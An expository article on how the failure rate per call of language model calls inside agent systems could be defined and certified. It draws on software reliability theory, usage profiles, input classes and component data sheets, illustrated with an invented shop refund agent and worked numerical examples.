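# Certifying the failure rate of language model calls inside agent systems

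## What a failure rate per call is

The failure rate per call is the probability that a language model's response to the next request will not meet the written requirement for that request. Many commercial products now send a model thousands of requests a day, each for a small piece of work. An engineer who buys a relay expects the manufacturer to supply a failure rate and uses it to calculate how often the finished machine will break down. People who build software on language models would like to do the same, with a figure that somebody has certified.

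*The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) describes two speakers at the 1968 NATO conference on software engineering who complained that a customer had to buy software "almost as an act of faith in the supplier". They asked for experiments that would measure a program's performance against its specification, with more experiments where the buyer wanted more confidence. Most of the vocabulary needed here comes from software reliability engineering, which developed from about that time.

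### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop handles refund requests with an agent system, a program in which model calls choose actions, tools carry them out, and the results feed later calls. A customer writes that two of the three glasses she ordered arrived broken. The program sends the model a text containing standing instructions with the refund policy, the customer's message, her order record (three glasses at €12 each) and a description of the available tools, including one that issues refunds. The model returns a tool call, a short record in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its fields. The record should name the refund tool and give the order number and the sum of €24. The program checks the format and passes the record to the payment system. It then includes the payment system's confirmation in the input to another model call, which writes a letter to the customer.

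A call is one request to the model with its full input, together with the one response it returns. The model in this invented agent keeps no memory between calls, so the program has to copy anything relevant from earlier steps into each input. The refund decision and the letter come from two different call sites, which are places in the program with their own prompt and purpose. Each site also has its own requirement. A response at the refund site must give the right tool, the right order and the sum due under the policy, all in the fixed format, while the requirement at the letter site would concern tone and content. A model that does well at one site may do badly at the other. The configuration is everything that determines how the model answers: its version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the tool definitions, any filters, the provider and its routing.

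Suppose the model returns a sum of €36 in the correct format, the payment system pays it, and the shop loses €12. That response is a failure. A response with a missing bracket is also a failure, even though the program would detect the error immediately and no money would be paid.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependability distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers to its users deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error; it is dormant until it causes one, and active when it does.

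In the refund agent, the fault might be a sentence in the standing instructions: "If goods arrive damaged, refund the order." Whoever wrote it had single-item orders in mind, and the fault stays dormant while customers buy one glass at a time. When a parcel arrives with two of its three glasses broken, the model returns €36, the refund for the whole order. The call has failed, because its response is the only service it delivers. For the surrounding agent system, the €36 is so far only an error, a wrong value inside the program. If a later rule compares the sum with the price of the damaged items and blocks the payment, the agent system has not failed. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) states the general relation: a software failure is an internal error of any larger system that contains the software, and it may or may not spread to other components and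 cause that system to fail. A builder who knows how often calls fail therefore still doesn't know how often refunds go wrong.

Avižienis and colleagues count a service as failed in two cases: when it departs from its specification, and when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A failure rate that a third party can check has to count only the first case, because an assessor can only compare a response with a written requirement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, point out that language models come without such a specification, so people tend to decide informally what counts as a failure. This is a serious obstacle for a general chat service, but less of one for a call site with one narrow job, because its builder can write the requirement.

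It is often impossible to locate the fault behind a language model's failure. The cause may lie somewhere in billions of learned weights, or in an unlucky combination of prompt and message. This matters less for a failure rate than it might seem, because the number of faults is a poor guide to how often failures occur. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that became active, on average, about once every 5,000 years. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that becomes active every five years lowers it by 0.2.

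### Reliability, accuracy, safety and security

Reliability is the probability of failure-free operation for a stated exposure under stated conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues start from the American standard definition, which gives the exposure as a period of time. Because a language model works on request, they count future tasks instead. Reliability over n tasks is then the probability that all n succeed, and the failure probability is one minus the reliability for a single task.

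Benchmark accuracy differs from the failure rate per call, though people often confuse the two. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and accuracy is the share a model answers correctly. The benchmark's compilers chose the questions, often for their difficulty, and the score describes performance on that selection. The shop needs to know how the model will perform on messages its customers have not yet written. A model that scores 92% on a hard public test might fail one refund call in twenty or one in five hundred. Zhao does not dismiss benchmark results as evidence of reliability, but asks for a justified argument connecting the test questions to the intended use.

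Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Safety and reliability don't imply each other. An agent that hands half of its plain cases to a human clerk, when it is required to handle them itself, fails constantly but harms nobody. Another might fail only once in a hundred thousand calls, but refund every order in the database when it does. A failure rate averaged over all calls hides this difference unless someone also sorts the failures by severity and measures a separate rate for the grave ones.

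A failure rate has a more serious limitation for security, which concerns deliberate attack. The rate is an average over the messages that customers ordinarily send, but a fraudster who has found a wording that makes the model approve any refund will send that wording every time. Zhao makes the same point about adaptive attackers, who choose their inputs in response to the defences, and concludes that a security claim needs its own adversarial testing.

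### Calls, hours and whole tasks

Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, cite two well-known requirements. For the flight control software of civil airliners, the usual limit on catastrophic failure is a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Some protection systems for nuclear reactors must meet a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. The units differ because flight control runs continuously, while a protection system acts only when the reactor enters a potentially dangerous state, so engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand. The failure rate per call applies this idea to ordinary requests instead of safety functions.

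The failure rate per hour is the failure rate per call multiplied by the number of calls per hour. Suppose, for illustration, that the refund call fails 0.33% of the time. A shop that makes ten such calls an hour will see a failure about every thirty hours, while a shop that makes a thousand with the same model and configuration will see about three every hour. A supplier who does not know how many calls a shop makes therefore cannot give the hourly rate.

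The failure probability of a whole task is a third quantity, and the preferred one in much of the recent literature. In his worked example, Zhao takes one billing-dispute conversation, which may run over several turns, as the unit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability over tasks because the prompts within a task depend on one another, and they exclude agent systems from their model because memory and tool use link one outcome to the next. A rate per call inside an agent therefore needs care, but it is still meaningful. If someone picks one call at random from all those the shop will make next month, that call has some probability of being a failure, however closely it is related to its neighbours. The dependence between calls becomes a problem when the builder tries to calculate the failure probability of a task from the rate per call.

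### Why a program has a probability of failure

Conventional software handles a given input in a given state the same way every time, whether correctly or incorrectly. Littlewood and Strigini report that newcomers to the field often ask what probability has to do with its failures. They answer that the uncertainty comes from how the software is used. Nobody can foresee exactly which inputs will arrive, and nobody knows which untried inputs would trigger a fault, since developers would repair any fault they knew about. Failures are therefore unpredictable to the user, although each has a fixed cause.

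For a deterministic program the calculation is short. Write P(x) for the probability that the next input is x, and let f(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is then

p = Σ P(x) · f(x),

the sum running over all possible inputs. In words, p is the total probability of the inputs on which the program fails. The distribution P is the usage profile, and p plainly depends on it.

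Language models usually add a second source of chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same message with the same order record can bring back €24 on Monday and €36 on Tuesday. In the formula, f(x) gives way to q(x), the probability that a response to x is a failure, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

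p = Σ P(x) · q(x).

The theory needs little adjustment for this change. Strigini and Littlewood had already encountered programs that failed only occasionally on seemingly identical inputs, because of some unusual state of the machine, and they advised treating that state as part of the input. One could treat the random draw the same way. But a single passing test is weaker evidence for a model. A deterministic program that passes on x once will pass on x again as long as the program and machine stay the same, whereas q(x) may still be 0.3 for a model that has passed once.

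Two models can also have the same failure rate, p = 1%, and behave differently. One might always fail on a particular 1% of messages and never on the rest, while the other has a 1% chance of failing on each message. Retrying would usually fix a failure of the second model but never of the first. Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness in sampling, at least in principle, leaving only the uncertainty about which messages will arrive.

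### From one call to many

Builders want the rate per call mainly because agents make many calls. If each call fails with probability p, if calls fail independently of one another, and if the task succeeds only when every call does, then a task of n calls succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A complicated refund, with several look-ups, a request for photographs and a partial payment, might take 20 calls. At a failure rate of 0.33% per call, such a task succeeds with probability 0.9967²⁰, or 93.6%, so about one in sixteen fails. The success rate would be 98.4% with 5 calls and 71.9% with 100. By the same formula, a builder who wants 99% of 20-call tasks to succeed needs a model that fails on no more than about 0.05% of calls.

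Reliability engineers call this the series model, after a series circuit, which goes dead when any component breaks. The chapter *Assessing Product Reliability* in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, sets out the model's conditions. Each component must fail or survive independently of the others, at least until the first failure, and that first failure must bring down the system. The components may have different failure rates, in which case one multiplies their success probabilities. The 93.6% holds only if both conditions are true of the refund agent, and neither obviously is, because the same muddled message may appear in the input of several calls and a later step may catch a wrong sum.

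### Three classes of message

The 0.33% failure rate is an average over messages that vary widely in difficulty. An input class is a group of inputs for which an assessor measures one failure rate. The invented shop sorts its refund calls into three input classes.

| Class | Messages in it | Invented failure rate per call | 20 calls all succeed, if the series model holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain requests: one order, one complaint | 0.1% | 98.0% |
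| B | Messages about several orders | 1% | 81.8% |
| C | Long or contradictory histories | 8% | 18.9% |

The message about the broken glasses belongs to class A. In a class B message, for example, a customer wants refunds for a lamp from March and a rug from May but wants to keep the cushion that came with the rug. A class C message might come from a customer who has written eleven times and been promised a refund by one clerk and refused it by another, while the order record shows a partial payment that nobody mentions. Calls in class C fail eighty times as often as calls in class A, with the same model, prompt and settings. The average failure rate of 0.33% is specific to one invented shop, where most messages are simple.

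## Whether the rate can belong to the model alone

A failure rate per call cannot belong to the model alone, because it also depends on the system around the model. The rate is p = Σ P(x) · q(x), where P(x) is the usage profile and q(x) is the probability of failure on input x. The supplier influences q(x) by training the model, but P(x) depends on who the customers are, what they buy, and what the program does with their messages before the model receives them.

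Nobody can list every input, so assessors work with input classes. Adding up the inputs class by class turns the formula into

p = h₁p₁ + h₂p₂ + … + hₙpₙ,

where hᵢ is the share of calls that fall in class i and pᵢ is the failure rate inside that class.

Suppose the shop sells a copy of its refund agent to a marketplace where hundreds of small traders share one checkout. The marketplace keeps the same model, prompt and settings, but its customers often have several orders open at once, and their disputes with traders can last for weeks.

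| Class | Failure rate in the class | Share of the shop's calls | Contribution to the shop's rate | Share of the marketplace's calls | Contribution to the marketplace's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain requests | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 50% | 0.05% |
| B, several orders | 1% | 8% | 0.08% | 30% | 0.30% |
| C, long or contradictory histories | 8% | 2% | 0.16% | 20% | 1.60% |
| All calls | | 100% | 0.33% | 100% | 1.95% |

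The marketplace will have between 19 and 20 failures per thousand calls, and the shop will have three or four. A failure rate of 0.33%, correctly certified at the shop, would be too low by a factor of six at the marketplace, even with no change to the code.

The profile depends on the builder's program as well as the customers, because the program decides which inputs reach the model. If the shop adds a filter that sends class C messages to a human clerk, the failure rate of the remaining calls drops from 0.33% to 0.17%. If the shop instead saves money by answering all class A messages with a fixed rule, the model receives only the harder messages and fails on 2.4% of them. The shop then has fewer failures a day than it did originally, because the model no longer fails on any class A messages, but the rate per call is seven times as high.

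Even q(x) depends on the builder as well as the supplier. The builder writes the prompt and tool descriptions, which affect how the model responds, and sets the requirement that decides whether a response is a failure. Zhao points out that users of the same system may have different requirements. For example, a response that leaves the delivery charge out of a refund is correct at a shop that never refunds delivery but a failure at one that does.

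### Rated parts and software

Makers of physical parts face a much milder version of this problem. Hamlet, Mason and Woit observe in *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components* that a mechanical part's reliability depends on its physical environment, so its maker can state it for any use within a tolerance range. A relay manufacturer might test at the highest permitted current and temperature and quote the result for all less demanding conditions, assuming that a lighter load will not wear out the contacts sooner. The relay's reliability still depends on how people use it, but a few measurable quantities describe that use, and the relay behaves much the same when those quantities change slightly.

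The inputs of a program have no such ordering. A program can correctly handle customer orders of two items and of four items and fail on every order of three. Hamlet and colleagues explain that a component's profile inside a system depends on its position and on what the other components do. The profile can also be "spikey", with most of the probability on a few inputs. If the shop ships a cracked batch of vases, half of the next week's messages may be near copies of one complaint, and that week's failure rate will depend heavily on how the model handles it. Hamlet and colleagues conclude that nobody can justify a standard test profile for a software component.

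It is hard even to say which inputs to a language model are neighbours. Zhao cites experiments in which Sclar and colleagues changed the format of prompts but not their meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Zhao warns that an assessor cannot tell from this how often real users meet a bad format. But the result undermines any tolerance range based on similarity of meaning, because a model may handle one wording well and fail on another that a clerk would take to mean the same thing.

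### The supplier's dilemma

*Theory of Software Reliability Based on Components* (Hamlet, Mason and Woit, 2001) describes the resulting dilemma. A component's developer cannot know how buyers will use it, and so cannot certify it for an arbitrary use. But if each buyer has to certify each component first, building systems from components "loses much of its appeal". Stafford and McGregor (2002) write that other people will use the developer's figures "in unknown contexts for unknowable reasons". The supplier of a general-purpose language model faces an extreme case of this problem, since the same model may handle refunds for one customer and write code for another.

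The buyer's situation is slightly different for language models than for the components of 2001. The shop could have written its own sorting routine, but it could hardly have trained its own model, so buying one makes sense even if the shop must do all the testing. In that case, though, the shop gains nothing from certification, because it must still write the requirement, collect representative messages, run the test calls and pay someone to judge the responses, just as it would for an uncertified model.

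A supplier could certify something that does not depend on use, such as the care that went into the product, but Hamlet and colleagues don't accept this as quality information. To them, a statement that the developer inspects its work carefully is only an assurance that the developer is trying to do a good job, and a system designer cannot calculate anything from it.

Counting the faults that the supplier has found and repaired doesn't help either. Many of them may resemble the 5,000-year faults in Adams's IBM data. The average customer would wait 5,000 years to see such a fault, but it would appear about twice a year across 10,000 installations.

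The average also hides differences between customers. The ambiguous instruction to "refund the order" does no harm at a shop that sends one item per parcel, but it might cause a failure every week at a shop that sells glasses in threes. The rate at which a fault causes failures therefore depends on the usage profile, as p does.

Suppliers test their models extensively before release, but mostly to find faults. Zhao calls this debug testing, which looks for hard and suspicious cases, and distinguishes it from acceptance testing, which imitates real use to support a decision about the finished system. He compares debug testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds difficult, and acceptance testing to a driving test. If the shop collects its 500 hardest messages and the model fails on 60 of them, the shop learns a lot about its prompt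 but little about its failure rate.

### What a supplier can say without a profile

A supplier who knows nothing about the buyer's profile can still make some useful claims. The simplest is that the failure rate is constant over a declared input domain. If q(x) equals c for every input in the domain, then p = c for every profile within it, because the probabilities P(x) add up to one. Similarly, if q(x) always lies between two limits, so does p. Keeping the rate constant or nearly constant requires a narrow domain. The supplier of the refund model could not declare a single rate for all three classes, whose rates run from 0.1% to 8%, and might have to restrict the claim to plain requests in one language. It would also need evidence that the rate is about the same throughout the domain, and the buyer would need a way to keep other messages out.

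A bound on the worst input class covers a wider domain. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so a model whose failure rate is at most 8% in every class will fail on at most 8% of calls under any mix of those classes. This bound holds for the shop but is almost useless there, because the shop's actual rate is 0.33%, about a twenty-fourth of the bound. A builder who needs a rate below 1% would have to reject a model that easily achieves it. Excluding class C from the claim would lower the bound to 1%, but the builder would then need another way to handle those messages.

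The supplier can also publish the rates of all the classes in a table and let buyers insert their own shares. Hamlet and colleagues propose this solution to the dilemma and call the table a data sheet. It requires the supplier to test each class separately, including classes that few buyers care about, and each buyer to know its own shares. It is doubtful that buyers can know them well enough, and Mason (2002), in *Probabilistic Program Analysis for Software Component Reliability*, lists this among the open problems of his own version of the approach.

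Both the table and the worst-class bound are weakened by the fact that a class rate is an average over the messages in the class. The marketplace's customers may write their plain requests in five languages, or on phones with many typing errors, so 0.1% may not be the right figure for class A there. Zhao treats this as a separate part of the assessment, which he calls local probabilistic robustness, the probability that the system meets the requirement across the different ways a particular group of users might phrase the same request. A supplier can reduce the problem by making the classes narrower, but each additional class needs its own tests.

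A proof that covers all inputs would be better than any of these, because if q(x) is zero for every input x, p is zero under every profile. Such a proof is feasible for some narrow properties, such as correct formatting. The software that draws the model's tokens can exclude, at each step, every token that would break the required format. If that software is correct and the response does not reach a length limit, the response cannot be missing a bracket, whatever the customer wrote. But this proof leaves out most of the requirement, because a correctly formatted response can still contain the wrong refund amount. To prove that the amount is always right, someone would first have to define formally what every possible customer message means, which nobody knows how to do.

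None of these claims would protect the shop from fraud. In the formula, an attacker can choose a profile that puts all the probability on a single message x*, which makes the failure rate q(x*). That value can be close to 1 even in a class where the model fails on only 0.1% of ordinary messages, so neither the table nor the worst-class bound limits it. A rate that was constant for every individual input would limit it, but sampling ordinary messages cannot show that the rate stays the same for strange wordings no tester has thought of, and the attacker can also send messages outside the declared domain. A proof does hold for hostile inputs, but only for the property proved, so a proof that refunds are correctly formatted would not prevent fraudulent ones.

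### How far the mix moves real models

The failure rate depends on the profile as a matter of arithmetic, but how strongly it does so for real models has to be measured. With two classes, the failure rate changes by the shift in their shares multiplied by the gap between their failure rates. If the model does equally well on both, changing the mix has no effect.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that the mix of tasks can greatly change a model's success rate. They applied HIP-LLM, their statistical method for assessing language models, to the reading tests BoolQ (yes/no questions about short passages) and RACE-H (multiple-choice questions at high-school level). GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly but only 55.2% of the RACE-H questions. The researchers then considered hypothetical users for whom RACE-H questions made up 10%, 51.7% or 90% of tasks and BoolQ questions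 the rest. Weighting GPT-4o's two scores by these shares gives success rates of 87%, 72% and 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H, so the same mixes give 89%, 87% and 85%. The full method, which also expresses the uncertainty of each estimate, likewise showed that the mix mattered much more for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's score of 55.2% is somewhat suspect, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same test. The paper's description of its RACE-H curves also ranks GPT-4o above both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5, which is hard to reconcile with Haiku's 85.9% in the table of scores. An error in running or marking the test might explain this. The calculation would still be valid for any model with a 36-point gap between two reading tests, but the experiment is weak evidence that such a gap is typical. The mixes also did not come from real users. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou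 and colleagues say they had no usage data and used the test sets as a substitute.

A later experiment with the same two tests found almost no effect on the average. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the questions in one continuous conversation. They analysed the answers with a hidden Markov model, which accounts for earlier tasks influencing later ones, and recalculated the reliability for four mixes.

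| Assumed mix | Share of BoolQ | Share of RACE-H | Mean reliability | Width of the 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly BoolQ | 90% | 10% | 0.9027 | 0.2072 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 0.8966 | 0.2004 |
| In proportion to test size | 48.3% | 51.7% | 0.8963 | 0.2025 |
| Mostly RACE-H | 10% | 90% | 0.8905 | 0.2652 |

Between the two extreme mixes, 80% of the tasks switch from one test to the other, but the mean changes by only 1.2 percentage points. The two tests must therefore have been about equally hard for this model, with a gap of roughly 1.5 points. The credible interval, which contains the true reliability with 95% probability under the statistical model, is much wider than the differences between the means. It also widens by about a third when most of the tasks come from RACE-H. A certificate states a bound, so it could be sensitive to the mix even where the mean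 is stable.

The stable mean is less reassuring for an agent builder than it looks, because when the builder needs a lower failure rate, a smaller difference between classes can push the rate above it. In this experiment, changing the mix raised the failure rate from 9.7% to just under 11%, an increase of an eighth. The same increase of 1.2 points would take the shop from 0.33% to about 1.5%, nearly five times its original rate.

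### The case for a general score

Zhao concludes that an assessor should state reliability for specified users and conditions of use. He asks how often a particular population will experience a particular failure, over a stated number of requests or period of time, with a fixed version of the service. His article proposes a research programme, which he says nobody has yet validated as a whole. He also co-authored both experiments with changed mixes, so they do not independently support his view. But his central claim does not depend on them, because it follows from the definition of the rate.

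People who prefer a general score can reply that buyers mostly want to know which model is better, and that this question is easier to answer. If one model has a lower failure rate than another in every class, it also has a lower rate under every mix, because the same shares apply to both models. A supplier could show this without knowing anything about the buyer. Zhao accepts benchmarks for comparing models and tracking their progress, as do Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues.

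The ranking of two models depends on the mix of tasks when each model is better at some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than Haiku 3.5 on BoolQ (90.0% against 88.3%) and slightly worse on RACE-H (84.0% against 85.9%). Taken at face value, these scores make Sonnet the better choice for a mix of the two with less than 47% RACE-H questions, and Haiku the better choice above that. The differences are small enough to be partly chance. Such reversals should be rarer between a strong and a weak model, so a general score is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist in that case.

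A more ambitious argument is that a model has one underlying ability, which its results on many tests reveal and which predicts how it will do on tasks that nobody has tested. Psychometricians have long analysed examinations in this way. In their simplest model, the probability of failure depends only on the difference between the candidate's ability a and the difficulty d(x) of the question:

q(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − d(x))).

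When ability and difficulty are equal, the candidate fails half the time, and each extra unit of ability divides the odds of failure by about 2.7. If language models behaved like this, the number a would belong to the model alone, and a supplier could certify it.

A certified ability still would not be a failure rate. Suppose the refund agent's three class rates fit the formula, and the supplier releases a model whose ability is one unit higher. The class rates fall to 0.04%, 0.37% and 3.1%. The shop's overall rate drops from 0.33% to 0.12% and the marketplace's from 1.95% to 0.75%, but the marketplace still has about six times the shop's failure rate. Greater ability cannot remove that difference, because it comes from how difficult each business's messages are. To get from a certified ability to a failure rate, a buyer would again need a usage profile, this time showing how often messages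 of each difficulty arrive rather than messages on each subject.

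## A data sheet for a model: failure rates by input class

The data sheet that Hamlet and colleagues propose lists a failure rate fᵢ for each input class. A buyer who knows the share hᵢ of its calls in each class can compute the reliability without running a test:

R = Σ hᵢ(1 − fᵢ).

This is one minus the failure rate p, so the same sheet gives the shop 0.9967 and the marketplace 0.9805.

Hamlet and colleagues point out that anyone can check such figures scientifically, and that buyers have legal remedies if the supplier lied. But the figures are easy to misread. Their example is a reliability better than 1 − 10⁻⁴ per execution, with 99% confidence. The 99% describes the testing procedure, which yields a true bound at least 99 times in a hundred. Hamlet and colleagues instead explain the example as at most one chance in a hundred of a failure in 10,000 trials. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, the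 chance of at least one failure in that many trials is about 63%.

Inside a system, a component often receives its inputs from another component. Hamlet and colleagues therefore add a second mapping, which turns the profile at a component's input into a profile at its output. The buyer runs the component on a sample of inputs from each class i and records the share tᵢⱼ of the outputs that belong to class j of the next component. The next component then receives inputs of class j with the weight

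kⱼ = Σᵢ hᵢtᵢⱼ.

This takes test runs, but nobody has to judge whether the outputs are correct.

### A worked example, corrected

Hamlet and colleagues illustrate both mappings with two numerical components. The first takes a whole number between −65,535 and 65,535 and returns the square root of its distance from 13, which the second takes as input.

| Component | Input class | Failure rate | Share of inputs |
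|---|---|---|---|
| First | Negative numbers | 1% | 30% |
| First | Zero | 0% | 10% |
| First | Positive numbers | 0.1% | 60% |
| Second | 0 or less | 10% | 0% |
| Second | 1 to 10 | 0% | 10.2% |
| Second | 11 to 100 | 0% | 14.1% |
| Second | Above 100 | 2% | 75.7% |

The shares for the first component are given, and the second component's come from the mapping. An input of zero always produces the square root of 13, about 3.6, which is in the class from 1 to 10. Hamlet and colleagues ran 1,000 random negative numbers and 1,000 random positive ones. The output was above 100 for 85.0% of the negative numbers and 83.6% of the positive ones, so the weight of that class is 0.3 × 0.850 + 0.6 × 0.836, or 0.757.

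The first component's reliability is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.999 = 0.9964. The paper gives 0.896 because it uses 0 as the reliability for the input zero, when 0 is the failure rate. The second component's reliability is 0.102 + 0.141 + 0.757 × 0.98 = 0.985, but the paper gives 0.986. The pair's reliability is therefore 0.981, not the published 0.883. A designer who trusted the published value would expect the pair to fail on 11.7% of inputs, six times the correct rate of 1.9%.

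The sample also missed 13, the only input that produces an output of exactly 0, which puts the second component in its worst class. A random sample of 1,000 positive numbers has about a 1.5% chance of including it. If all positive numbers are equally likely, the omission hardly matters, because 13 makes up about nine in a million inputs. But if half of the positive inputs were 13s, the second component's failure rate would rise from 1.5% to 4.0%.

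### From the refund decision to the letter

In the refund agent, the response at the refund site becomes part of the input at the letter site. Suppose the letter call has three input classes: full refund, part refund and refusal. The €24 for two of the three glasses is a part refund. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Letter class | Failure rate of the letter call | Share after class A messages | After class B | After class C | Share of the shop's letters | Share of the marketplace's letters |
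|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 0.2% | 80% | 30% | 10% | 74.6% | 51.0% |
| Part refund | 0.5% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 18.1% | 28.5% |
| Refusal | 3% | 5% | 20% | 60% | 7.3% | 20.5% |

The letter call fails 0.46% of the time at the shop and 0.86% at the marketplace. The marketplace's difficult messages lead to more refusals, and refusals are harder to write.

A wrong refund decision can also put a letter in the wrong class. If the model returns €36 for the glasses, the letter call has to confirm a full refund. Hamlet and colleagues acknowledge that when one component is incorrect, the profile calculated for the next one is wrong. They found ways to make the calculation err on the safe side, but considered the work unfinished. At most 0.33% of the shop's letters can end up in the wrong class, so the effect on the letter profile is small.

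The amount of work is a more practical objection. Stafford and McGregor, in *Issues in Predicting the Reliability of Composed Components*, doubt that the mappings will scale to larger systems. If two call sites have ten classes each, the link between them needs a table of a hundred shares. Hamlet and colleagues also concede that computing the mappings takes almost as much work as running a small random test on the whole system. The shop has to run the refund call on sample messages to fill in its table, and it could easily run the letter call on the results too. Using the table does save on judging outputs, which for a language model may cost more than the calls.

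### Using a component and invoking it

Multiplying the reliabilities of two components is correct only if neither figure already includes the other component's failures. Hamlet and colleagues explain this with D. L. Parnas's distinction between using and invoking. A component *uses* another if it calls the other and counts as incorrect whenever the other does not work properly. It merely *invokes* the other if it passes control to it but its own correctness does not depend on what the other does.

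Suppose the shop's programmer writes a routine that assembles the model's input, calls the model and pays the sum in the response. If the routine is required to pay what the refund policy allows, it uses the model, so every wrong sum from the model is also a failure of the routine. If the programmer's own mistakes add 0.1%, a test of the routine will show a failure rate of about 0.43%. A builder who then multiplied the routine's reliability by the model call's reliability would count the model's failures twice and get a failure rate of 0.76%.

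Hamlet and colleagues solve this by splitting the calling program in two at the call. In the refund agent, the part before the call must copy the customer's message and order record into the input correctly. The part after the call must pay exactly the sum in the response. When the model returns €36, the payment code is correct to pay that sum, and only the model call has failed. The shop still loses €12, but each part now has a requirement that a tester can check separately.

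Hamlet and colleagues also restrict components to units that make no outside calls. A hosted model that searches the web before it answers violates this restriction. Its failure rate includes the failures of the search service and may change when that service does.

### Classes in ordinary language

The data sheet gives one failure rate per class, so the supplier has to decide how often each input within a class should come up in testing. Hamlet and colleagues observe that users have trouble estimating even what share of their inputs falls in each class, and usually can't estimate how often particular inputs occur within a class. They therefore treat all inputs in a class as equally likely, which makes the failure rate of a class the proportion of its inputs on which the component fails.

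A supplier can draw at random from the whole numbers up to 65,535, but not from all possible plain refund requests. No list of those requests exists, and if it did, most of its entries would be strings that no customer would write. The supplier has to take test messages from a source such as old customer mail or paid writers, and that source determines how common each kind of message is within a class. The published rate is then right for buyers whose messages resemble those from the source.

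The boundaries between classes are also unclear. The specification of a numerical routine often suggests natural classes, such as negative and positive numbers. Customer messages have no such divisions, though the data around them can help define classes. A program can count the customer's open orders and earlier messages, and check whether a clerk has already made a decision. It cannot as easily detect a contradictory history, which is part of the description of class C.

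The supplier and the buyer must sort messages the same way, or the buyer will multiply its shares by the wrong rates. Suppose the marketplace's sorting program puts a fifth of its class C messages into class A. The marketplace would then calculate a failure rate of 1.63%, although its true rate is 1.95%. A supplier can prevent this by publishing its own sorting program with the data sheet.

### Variation within a class

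Even messages that ask for the same thing can have different failure rates. Sclar and colleagues found a 76-point gap between prompt formats, but that result is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from an old model and from few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples before the question. Zhao also describes a comparison by Zhou and colleagues of models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models adapted to follow instructions were more stable across prompts, but they avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers. The size of the effect therefore depends on the model, so a supplier would have to measure it for the model on the data sheet.

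An agent builder can eliminate some of this variation by having the program assemble every prompt from the same template. The layout then stays the same from call to call, though the customer's own words still vary. Because the layout is part of the configuration, the sheet has to describe a model together with its prompt, and it no longer applies if the buyer rearranges that prompt.

Zhao's local probabilistic robustness is a way to model what remains. He separates the demand d, such as a refund for two broken glasses out of three, from the inputs x that express it. The distribution K_u(x | d) gives the probability that a member of the user population u will express the demand d as the input x. With q(x) as the failure probability on a given input, the failure probability for the demand is

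r_u(d) = Σ K_u(x | d) · q(x),

and local probabilistic robustness is one minus this value.

Suppose the shop's customers describe the broken glasses in full sentences 75% of the time and in fragments ("2 of 3 glasses smashed, refund pls") 25% of the time. The model fails on 0.05% of the full sentences and 0.25% of the fragments, so its overall failure rate is 0.1%. Another shop, whose customers mostly write on their phones, might get 80% fragments. Its failure rate for the same demand would be 0.21%, about twice as high. If all plain requests behave like this one, the other shop's class A failure rate is also about twice the rate on the data sheet.

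K_u is difficult to determine. Zhao suggests looking at how users have edited their own messages, collecting alternative wordings that occur naturally, and asking people to phrase a request under controlled conditions. Each variant must preserve the demand. "Money back for the glasses" is shorter, but it omits the fact that one glass is intact, so a different response may be correct. Zhao notes that closeness in an embedding, a numerical representation that places similar texts near each other, does not show that a variant makes the same demand or that users would write it.

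If the frequencies are uncertain, Zhao recommends taking the worst result across a set of plausible distributions. He also warns against counting the same variation twice. A supplier who tests on a representative sample of one shop's real messages has already included that shop's wording in the class rate and should not add an allowance for it.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

The theory's predictions are exact if the failure rate is a step function over the inputs, constant within each class and changing only at the boundaries. GlobalSpec's *Component-Based Software Development* identifies departures from this shape as a way to show the theory wrong. It describes a simple experiment with two components in series. The experimenter tests each component separately in all its classes, calculates the values for the combined system, and then measures the actual system to see how far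 the calculation was off.

Hamlet and colleagues expected the first such experiments to show disagreement, which would help them find mistakes in the theory. A preliminary experiment with grep, the Unix text-search program, gave "promising results" and taught them more about the code that connects components. Later work on the theory began with run time, which GlobalSpec describes as its most straightforward application. Every execution of a program gives a run time, but if a component fails once in a thousand executions, it takes thousands of executions to get a usable failure rate. Success in predicting run times would therefore only indirectly support predictions of reliability.

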